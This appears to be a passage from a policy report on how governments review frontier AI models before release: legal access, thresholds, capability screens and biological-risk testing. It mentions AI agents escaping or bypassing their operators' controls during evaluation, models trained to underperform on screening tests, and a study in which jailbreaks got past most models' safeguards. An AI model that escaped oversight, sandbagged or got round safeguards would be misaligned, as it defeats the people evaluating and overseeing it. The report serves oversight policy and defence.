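American guidance is moving in a similar direction. NIST is considering one part of its incident-response guidance for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for agents that bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation. These include confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying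 the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The cyber assessment is worth keeping because unauthorised agents still do harm through some capability, and limiting access to dangerous tools reduces that harm whatever its cause. But a third assessment is still needed to measure how often a model exceeds its instructions when nobody has asked it to. It could reuse the cyber testers' simulated networks, but it would need an earlier trigger. OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation, and a review scheduled for the weeks before release can come too late for that. Joe O'Brien of IAPS similarly wants the NSA's benchmarking to include models that companies use internally and may never release.

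### Specialised biological design tools

A review designed for chatbots can miss models that work with biological sequences instead of ordinary language. These models, called biological design tools, predict or generate proteins, genes and whole genomes. Hopkins's warning about an increase in the maximum possible harm concerned these tools. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers general-purpose models and biological tools in separate sections of its discussion of prevention.

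Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 1,107 such tools across 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools examined in detail, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the tools the analysts classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. The analysts found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and its accessibility, which suggests that developers were not restricting the more dangerous tools.

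Reviews designed for chatbots work poorly on these tools. A chatbot can refuse a request because its wording may reveal what the user wants. A model that receives a DNA sequence and returns another has no comparable evidence of intent, so officials would learn almost nothing from testing its refusals. Refusals can mislead even for chatbots, and Chan and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a language model's refusals poorly predicted the functional risk of the protein sequences it generated. Removing dangerous training data helps only partly. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out viruses that infect humans, but other researchers restored some of the missing ability with further training.

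Computing thresholds can also miss these tools. Hindustan Times reports that a relatively lightweight model can do advanced design work after further training on detailed biological data. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for biological models to address this, but a sufficiently small model would still fall below it.

The gap arguably matters less today than it may later. The Belfer Center considers easier access to expertise the most immediate risk, and chatbot reviews are designed to detect it. Researchers have used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. But Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and a laboratory confirmed the result. A novel sequence would also need other properties, such as the ability to spread between people, to cause a catastrophe.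 In 2024 CNAS proposed considering licences for a narrow set of design tools in the longer term, if potentially catastrophic capabilities began to appear.

That reply supports a narrow review of design tools, but waiting for clear evidence would be risky because many of the tools are open and nobody can recall published weights. A better trigger for review would be what a tool is designed to do, such as altering traits that make a pathogen more harmful, with computing power as a secondary test. Testers should also examine combinations of models, because separate tests of a chatbot and a design tool would miss what they can do together. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra, who helped build NIST's capacity to evaluate models, lists chatbots, agents and sequence-producing tools as different types of model. An agent can connect the other two, allowing someone with little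 training to operate a design tool through ordinary conversation.

### Risks outside the list

Any fixed list of categories directs testers towards dangers that officials already recognise. For example, scientists worry that mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of natural biological molecules, could evade immune systems and spread. Nobody has made such an organism. Chan and colleagues report an estimate that mirror bacteria may be possible within decades, though AI could shorten that time. A biological test built around known pathogens might not detect progress towards making them. Other risks fall between categories. Researchers once changed a drug-discovery model to select for toxicity instead of against it, and within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. If a review covered only biology and cyber, nobody might be responsible for assessing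 that model.

If governments dropped the categories, officials could no longer compare models or know which experts to call. The EU Code keeps four fixed risks and also requires developers to search for others, but developers have a commercial reason not to find new risks in their own products. A government could assign the search to a named office and require it to propose adding or removing categories at each scheduled revision.

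The search for unlisted risks would still compete with existing tests for money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Reserving a fixed share of testing time for this work would protect it when there is pressure to test a new cyber model first.

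## Legal authority, access and the choice of which models to review

A government can review a model only if it knows the model exists and can get access to it. In the United States, both depend on the developer's consent, because Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary scheme and Congress has passed no law that requires more. The European Union has had the legal power to demand access since August 2026. A full review takes weeks of skilled work, so any government also needs a rule for choosing which models get one.

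### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register, gives the work to the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA). They had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build a classified cyber benchmark and design a framework for developers. A developer that takes part would go through four steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
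2. Officials test the model on the classified benchmark and compare its result with a threshold set by the NSA Director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get the model early.

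Developers are not required to start the process, so a company that would rather not know whether its model is covered can avoid asking. There may also be no published threshold for a company to check if it is unsure.

The order is also ambiguous about what the NSA Director decides. It directs officials to "determine the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" and then assigns "such a determination" to the Director. That could mean setting the general threshold, deciding whether to designate a particular model, or both. If the Director decides model by model instead of applying one threshold to everyone, the Director could move the threshold without outsiders noticing.

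The 30 days are counted back from the first release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. If a developer plans to release a model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government's access would begin on 30 January at the earliest, two months before the public launch. But the order sets only a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, so a developer could offer a week of access and still be taking part. In return for access, the government must accept conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and the use of the developer's intellectual property.

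The licensing clause provides that nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This stops officials from treating the order as a source of licensing power, but it does not forbid a licence under another law. Section 5 expressly preserves departments' existing statutory powers, so the export licence that Commerce imposed on Anthropic in June was compatible with the order's text. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer can't use the order itself to challenge a designation in court.

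### The framework finished in August

The White House announced that it had met the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. According to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, the White House had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the government was asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. If that is accurate, the government now normally requests the maximum period of access described in the order.

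The framework was still secret when CBS News covered it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) and when Conner wrote about it in mid-October. By early December, nobody had reported that it had been published, that its terms had changed or that it had been extended to biology. The administration's public work on AI safety had moved to the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies set deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Neither step gives government testers any new access, because the auditors will work for the companies.

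Semafor reports that people familiar with the matter told Politico the framework's vetting would focus on US developers' top products and exempt lower-cost AI software. This would probably exempt many open models, meaning those whose weights anyone can download, because they are often cheap to use and many come from foreign companies. Some readers have taken it as an exemption for all open models, but the reported wording concerns price and origin, not openness.

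Testing time is scarce. Exempting models that score low on a quick test would save nearly as much of it as exempting all cheap models, and the test would still identify cheap models that are dangerous. Most cheap models are less capable than the leading products, but price is a poor guide to danger in cybersecurity, where an attacker may want to run thousands of copies of a model at once and will prefer a cheap one. Open weights increase the danger because users can remove the safeguards.

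Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. The answer matters most to the United Kingdom, whose AI Security Institute has tested American models before their release.

### What existing law allows

The order had to be voluntary because it doesn't rest on any law that could make it compulsory. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The order invokes no such statute. Recent Supreme Court doctrine supports this view. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political significance. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, judges also no longer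 defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

A licensing law might also face a First Amendment challenge. If courts treat a model or its output as protected speech, a licence would resemble a restraint on publication. The government would then probably need to set clear standards, decide quickly and give applicants access to a judge, and it would bear the burden of justifying each refusal. Courts haven't settled this question, but a bill with those protections would be more likely to survive if they decide that models are speech.

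In June the government relied on export-control law, which fits this purpose poorly. The law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if the person is in California. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that a model's future outputs do not exist yet, and that Commerce's export bureau has taken the position that potential access is not a release. Commerce could in principle have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights was to come from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce rescinded in May 2025.

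An export order controls who may receive a technology, and officials can issue one without testing anything, so even a sound order would not amount to a review. The US government therefore had a way to interrupt a release but no general right to examine a model beforehand.

Several critics argue that the threat of interruption makes the voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reached the same conclusion from the other side of politics. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) suggests that developers have probably decided that resisting would harm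 them more than complying. That is a plausible explanation of OpenAI's conduct in June, though the company also had commercial and safety reasons to cooperate. If the critics are right, developers bear much of the burden of a licensing law without the published standards and legal protections that a statute could give them.

### Access by agreement and access by law

CAISI was getting access to models by agreement long before the order. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that provided for access to major new models before and after their public release. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five developers and had completed over 40 evaluations, some of them on models with reduced safeguards. Removing a model's refusals and filters lets testers see what it can do without first spending weeks finding ways around them.

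These agreements also cover more subjects than the order, because CAISI's remit includes biological and chemical weapons. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer. A company can also decline to renew, or offer a model too late for much testing.

The United Kingdom also relies on developers' goodwill. Its government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and employs its own technical researchers. It has no statutory power to make a company hand over a model, so its access depends on whether developers want its expertise or the British government's approval. Most of the leading developers are American, which puts UK AISI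 in a weaker position than CAISI if the US government discourages them from sharing.

The European Union can evaluate models without the provider's consent. Under its AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the computing threshold for systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. Its AI Office can first demand documents. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access through a programming interface or other technical means, which can include source code. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider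 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Act does not create a routine review before release, so a provider can put a model on the European market without waiting for the AI Office to test it. A later investigation may come too late if the weights are already public. The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Basis | When testers get the model | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
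| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary framework | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No penalty in the order |
| CAISI | Agreements with five developers | Before and after release, under the 2024 agreements | No penalty |
| UK AISI | Voluntary cooperation | Often before release, by arrangement | No penalty |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | During an investigation | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

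The American arrangements give earlier but less certain access than the European one. No government in the table has a legal right to test every frontier model before its release.

### State laws and proposals in Congress

Several American states have passed frontier AI laws, but these mostly require developers to provide information. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* summarises four of these laws. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require yearly independent compliance audits from 2028, and Connecticut's law focuses on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. A federal tester could use these documents to identify which models to worry about, but would still need another way to get access to the models.

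In Congress, the main dispute has been whether a federal law should replace these state laws. A bipartisan draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By November, Trahan was reworking a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. De Mooy describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, as combining transparency duties with independent audits and security testing of frontier systems.

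Three members of the House released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties and give the government emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger rules. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the outline as a request for comment, with the legal text to follow.

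The framework Senator Maria Cantwell released on 7 October is more explicit about access. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that developers would have to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need, and that government and independent experts would test models continuously. NIST would write the standards, and auditors would verify compliance before release. Cantwell may soon chair the responsible Senate committee, because the Democrats won control of both chambers in November.

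*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes a version of a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. Outside evaluators registered with Commerce would regularly review each large developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model created a foreseeable, near-term risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of losses above $1 billion. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The bill would have ruled out the kind of letter that Anthropic received in June, so the company has an obvious interest in this part of the design. Requiring a judge's approval is still a sensible protection against arbitrary decisions,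 but the damage threshold is high enough that officials might struggle to prove their case before an attack.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed assessing risks before companies train advanced models or use them internally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his outline would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the companies and let the government block unsafe models. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent systems instead.

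*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper of uncertain authorship from November, borrows from the regulation of nuclear plants, dangerous pathogens and banks. It proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies define a common scale of hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, and publish it within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies. Unlike the executive order, this would bring biology and cyber under one set of rules. But a single scale could hide the differences between the two threats, so each level would need its own biological and cyber tests.

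None of these proposals is close to becoming law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will be hard to pass, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted, so a bill that Trump opposed would need substantial Republican support.

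### Voluntary or mandatory access

The best argument for voluntary access is that it has produced a lot of testing without a new law. Five developers joined CAISI's programme, and some gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that developers could simply agree to share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. It warns that any administration that inherited a mandatory checkpoint would use it as a political tool. In June, officials treated two companies differently without publishing a standard for either, which lends some support to that warning.

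Cooperation may also give testers more help than a legal duty would. A company that wants a useful result can lend its engineers, explain how best to prompt the model and fix problems as testers find them. If the law requires only access, a company's lawyers may offer the minimum, and testers who don't know how to use the model well will underestimate its capabilities.

The argument against relying on consent is that it lets developers decide which models the government sees. The Congressional Research Service identifies gaps that would arise if a major developer declined to take part, if the criteria for covered models were too narrow or if the review were too short. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund similarly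 argued that companies decide how far voluntary transparency goes. The coalition asked for mandatory, independent audits.

The leading American developers have mostly agreed to testing so far, which weakens the case that a law is urgently needed to reach them. But they have agreed while the results had no fixed consequences. Once a bad score can delay a product worth billions of dollars, a developer has more reason to withhold a model or submit it late. A repeatable process needs a firm rule for what happens after a bad score, and a voluntary scheme is likely to work worst with such a rule.

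Congress could separate access from approval, although much of the dispute treats them as inseparable. One law could require developers above a certain size to let the government test a model before release, with fines for refusal. A separate law, with a higher standard of proof, could give the government the power to stop a release. This would answer the coalition's complaint about access without requiring official approval for every release. Developers could still voluntarily offer more than the law required. The government would have to protect the information it received. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details about models, collected in federal systems, could attract attackers, and a mandatory scheme would collect more of those details.

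### Staff and money

An access law would achieve little if the government lacked people to use the access. CAISI's $10 million a year is small compared with other public spending on AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025, about 20 times as much, on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

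CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. The Associated Press reported in November that one director had been hired and fired within days in April, that his successor had resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST was now acting director. Other staff had also left. A White House office had recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. Some observers hope this arrangement will bring the centre more influence and funding, while critics fear political interference with its findings.

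The executive order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources agencies would have for technical work such as building the benchmark. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the order's cybersecurity clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The NSA has far more staff than CAISI, but the number of NSA staff who test AI models is not public.

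UK AISI has around $80 million a year, according to the Associated Press. Britain is separately funding biological work through a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which includes its new laboratory, according to Hindustan Times. The initiative's money for medicines and vaccines does not pay for model evaluations, but the laboratory could give UK AISI access to biological expertise that a general AI testing body would find hard to hire.

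The accord's private auditors could take over some routine checks. Logan Koepke of the technology nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing has left if companies evaluate their models internally and hire their own outside evaluators. Government testers can use classified information about real threats, which private auditors usually cannot see, and can compare models from competing companies under the same conditions. With a small budget, CAISI would do well to concentrate on that work.

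### Computing thresholds

Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. For a standard language model, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (its adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

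A model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations would exceed only one of the two best-known thresholds. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while Executive Order 14110 set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes both numbers as proxies for capability. They measure the computation used to train a model, which usually rises with capability but does not determine it.

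Training computation becomes a less reliable proxy for dangerous abilities over time. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that initially needed slightly more than 10²⁶ operations could be matched after about three and a half years by an equally dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁵, below both thresholds. A small model can also gain some of a large model's abilities with much less computation by learning from the large model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Training computation also excludes the extra computing time that a user gives the finished model to work on a hard problem.

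The EU has partly allowed for errors in its threshold of 10²⁵ training operations by treating it as a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation.

Anthropic's June proposal adds company size to the test. Its rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. The size requirement would spare universities and small companies the cost of compliance and keep the number of reviews manageable. But it would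 also exempt a small company that gave an existing open model dangerous new abilities.

### Capability screens

A capability screen is a short test used to decide whether a model needs a full review. A cyber screen might consist of automated tasks in a simulated network, while a biology screen might use a set of questions and computer-based exercises. A screen measures ability more directly than a count of operations, so it can identify a small but capable model for full review and exempt a large but less capable one.

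A screen needs a separate rule for choosing which models to test, because developers make many small models and minor variants, and testing all of them would be wasteful. A workable rule would require developers to screen models above a low computing threshold, then use the scores to decide which models get a full review. Biological design tools would be screened based on their function, since the computing threshold would miss many of them. Developers could run the screen themselves if officials repeated a sample of the tests to check that the companies had made a serious effort.

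Officials also have to choose how much of the screen to publish. De Mooy recommends a public computing or capability screen alongside the classified benchmark. Developers would then know in advance whether the government would review their model, which they can't know while the threshold is classified. She compares this approach to export controls, where the government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that brought a product under the rules but kept its assessment methods secret.

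If the screening test is public, developers can try to keep their models' scores below the threshold for full review. A company might train a model to do badly on the published tasks, or release it just before its score reaches the threshold. Officials could make this harder by publishing the threshold and the type of task but changing the individual tasks, and by randomly selecting a few low-scoring models for full review. A company does nothing wrong if its model scores below the threshold because it is less capable.

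### A worked example

Suppose developers release 20 models in a year and 4 of them are dangerous enough to need restrictions. A screen catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 20% of the other 16. On average, it sends 3.6 dangerous models and 3.2 harmless ones to full review, or about 7 a year. It misses the remaining 0.4 dangerous models a year, which go on sale without full review.

A miss rate of 0.4 a year means that the screen misses one dangerous model every two and a half years on average. If the screen's errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss in a year is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Over five years it rises to 88%. The errors may well not be independent, because a screen that lacks a certain kind of task will miss every model that is dangerous in that way.

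The table compares this screen with some alternatives, on the generous assumption that a full review never makes a mistake.

| Design | Full reviews a year | Dangerous models missed a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of every release | 20 | 0 |
| Screen that catches 90% and wrongly flags 20% | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| More sensitive screen that catches 97.5% and wrongly flags 50% | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| The 90% screen, with one developer refusing to take part | 5.1 | 1.3 |

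The more sensitive screen requires about 5 extra reviews a year to avoid 0.3 misses, or about 17 for each additional dangerous model it catches. The extra reviews could be worthwhile if a miss might lead to a pandemic, but may not be if it would lead to a few more intrusions that defenders could repair. Officials therefore have a reason to make the biological screen more sensitive than the cyber one.

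The last row assumes that the absent developer makes 5 of the 20 models, including 1 of the 4 dangerous ones. Its refusal to take part more than triples the number of misses, to 1.3 a year. Even a perfect screen would miss the dangerous model that the developer did not submit. In this example, getting the last developer to take part would prevent more misses than any improvement to the test, which is a strong practical argument for making access compulsory.

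The budget also limits the choice. If CAISI spent its whole $10 million on these reviews, it would have about $1.5 million for each of the 6.8 releases selected by the first screen, but only $500,000 each if it reviewed all 20. The actual amounts would be smaller because CAISI has other work to fund. Spreading the money over all 20 releases could make every review poor, and the perfect score in the first row would then no longer hold.

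### Review after further training

A model may become considerably more capable within six months of passing its review, because developers keep training models after release, connect them to new tools and find better ways to use extra computing time. Executive Order 14409 describes one period of access before the first release to partners and does not require a second review. CAISI's 2024 agreements are better suited to these changes because they also provided for access after release.

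A rule for repeat reviews has to count the combined size of small updates. If officials require a new review only when a single update uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original training, a developer could make three updates of 15% each, adding 45% in total, without triggering a review. California's law avoids this problem in its own threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which counts the original training together with later fine-tuning and other material modifications.

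The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 apply the one-third figure instead to companies that modify another company's model. A company that uses more than a third of the original model's training computation for its changes normally becomes a provider itself, with the legal duties that follow. This gives regulators someone to hold responsible for a large modification. But fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can take a tiny fraction of that computation, which would leave it well below the threshold.

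Computation should therefore be only one of several triggers for a repeat review. Officials could also require developers to rerun the screen when they give a model new tools or let it work unsupervised for much longer, and at least every six months while the model is on sale. A model would return to full review only if its score had risen by more than a stated amount. This would keep costs down, because most updates change little.

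Repeat reviews work poorly for open models because outsiders do much of the further training and have no reason to report it. Testers would have to fine-tune the model themselves before its weights become public and judge it on the most dangerous version they can produce.

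## Assessing biological risk

A sound review of biological risk has six stages. Officials choose the outcomes that matter most, list the steps at which a person would need help, pick tests for those steps, draw out the model's full ability, compare the results with a baseline, and judge what remains uncertain. Officials who start instead from the tests already available will measure what is easy to test, which in biology means written knowledge. Reviewers can do most of the review in a few weeks, but laboratory trials with people, which give the most direct evidence of uplift, take months.

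### From outcomes to steps

A Johns Hopkins guide by Melissa Hopkins advised CAISI to start with pandemics and work back to the capabilities that could cause them. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* similarly argues that oversight would benefit from a framework that clearly and specifically defines the outcomes of concern. "Help with dangerous biology" is too vague to test. "A small group without specialist training causes an outbreak with a known pathogen" specifies the attacker, the agent and the result, so testers can ask where such a group would get stuck.

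The most useful tests cover the steps where most attempts would fail, because a model's help could raise the chance of success most there. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 20% chance of planning correctly and a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work, so the overall chance of success was 1%. Perfect help with planning could raise that to 5% at most, while perfect help in the laboratory could raise it to 20%. Planning is much easier to test, so a review designed for convenience will measure the smaller effect.

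Testers can sort information by outcome too. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides 542 expert-written requests into 249 on a narrow range of catastrophic topics, 149 on research that scientists need but others could misuse, and 144 on biology that a model should always answer. The requests were written to test refusals, but the division would also help with capability tests, because a model that does well only on the last group gives officials no reason for alarm.

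### Four kinds of test

Officials want to know whether a person could do more harm with the model than without it, and some kinds of test measure this more directly than others.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether a model knows what specialists know, and how models compare | Whether a novice could ask for that knowledge or use it | Hours to days |
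| Expert red-teaming | Unexpected abilities, and the quality of advice over a long exchange | A score that a different panel would be sure to repeat | Days to weeks |
| Computer-based tasks for agents | Whether a model can finish digital laboratory work by itself | Whether the physical work would succeed | Days |
| Trials with people in a laboratory | Whether people do better with a model | The effect of later models, or success at a whole attack | Months |

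In June 2025, knowledge questions with automatic grading made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They are popular because no other kind of test allows easy numerical comparison across years and companies. But many are now too easy for the models. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for biological risk, had a week's access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the model outscored every human expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the next model beat every earlier one on three of four such tests. Officials can still use these scores to rank models, but not to judge how far a model is from a level that matters, because the models already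 score above the best human reference point.

Specialist red-teaming can find risks that a fixed list of questions misses. In 2023 Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts on a trial project, and its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* lists a repeatable method among its aims. Small panels make results hard to repeat. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post, says Anthropic's judgement of that model's biological and chemical risk relied mostly on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. If three experts split two to one, replacing one of them can reverse the verdict. A government could reduce this problem by giving every panel the same scenarios, hours and scoring sheet, and by having a second panel grade the same transcripts without knowing which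 model wrote them.

Agent tasks require a model to do the work instead of describing it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) set three tasks that combine biology with programming, including writing code for a laboratory robot that handles liquids. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. In three laboratory checks, the robot followed scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and assembled DNA with the expected sequences. These checks are better evidence than a written score, and they suggest that automation could reduce the need for manual skill, which now holds novices back. However, they were only three experiments with one model, and they covered a small part of what a biological project involves. SecureBio described GPT-5.5's results on its own agent tasks as strong but less conclusive than the knowledge results. It judged that one approach GPT-5.6 found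 in a computer exercise would be inconvenient for a malicious actor to carry out, which a computer score alone would not have revealed.

Only trials with human participants measure uplift directly. Marshall and colleagues call such trials expensive, slow and ethically constrained, and conclude that they can't replace tests of the models themselves.

### Drawing out what a model can do

A model scores zero on a task whether it refuses or is unable to do it. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, describes a RAND test in which Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks. The testers did not try to get round the refusals, so the scores gave little information about what those models could do. The open-weight models did surprisingly well, led by GLM-5.1. An official who read only the scores might conclude that the open-weight models were more capable.

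To avoid this, SecureBio asks developers for model versions without safety filters or safety training, and promises to say in its public report if its access was too limited. OpenAI turned off biological filtering on GPT-5.5 for SecureBio's week of testing, at least in the interface the testers used.

Safeguards can also be off unintentionally. Anthropic disclosed that contractors had held 133 million chats without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company searched the chats with one of its models, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. During the lapse, though, the relevant measure of risk was the model's capabilities without the filters.

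*An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, July 2026) mainly studies deliberate attacks on safeguards. The laboratory trained a model to write jailbreaks and reports that, on one set of 200 biological requests, the jailbreaks succeeded on every request against 10 of 14 leading models. This is evidence about how reliably models refuse, but the evidence of physical danger is less clear because the paper contradicts itself. The abstract describes laboratory work confirming that some designs could become real biological products, while the introduction states that the team did not carry out physical synthesis, for biosafety reasons. The claims about infection rest on computer predictions. The paper gives governments good reason to test safeguards, but they should see the laboratory records before treating it as a measurement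 of biological capability.

Even a fully cooperative model can underperform if testers give it too little time or computing power. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, a design exercise with RNA sequences, the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens, which would cost about $50. Human participants had two to three hours and, by the LessWrong reviewers' estimate, 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The reviewers recommended that Anthropic raise the budget or show how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower limit on the model's ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* instead tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to estimate an upper limit.

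Scores can also be too high if a developer has trained the model on the questions. SecureBio keeps some tasks private and compares performance on those with performance on the tasks it shares. It gives developers only summary scores so they can't identify particular tasks and train for them.

### Choosing a baseline

Liu and colleagues used an expert baseline, from which officials can learn that an agent can replace a specialist at a particular task, but not whether a novice would think of setting that task or would notice a wrong answer. Measuring uplift requires comparing two groups of similar people, only one of which has the model. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study of this kind, on eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet.

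The internet-only group is becoming harder to maintain. Search engines now put AI answers above their results, and researchers have to block those answers. Participants can also still use a chatbot at home. A group without AI also resembles real attackers less as more people get used to asking a model first. It is still worth keeping as a fixed baseline across trials.

Governments will need human baselines for their own tests, and collecting them takes time. The European Commission has chosen a consortium that includes SecureBio to develop biological evaluations over three years. The consortium's work includes running studies that calibrate AI performance against that of experts and building infrastructure to assess frontier models consistently.

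### The trial with 153 novices

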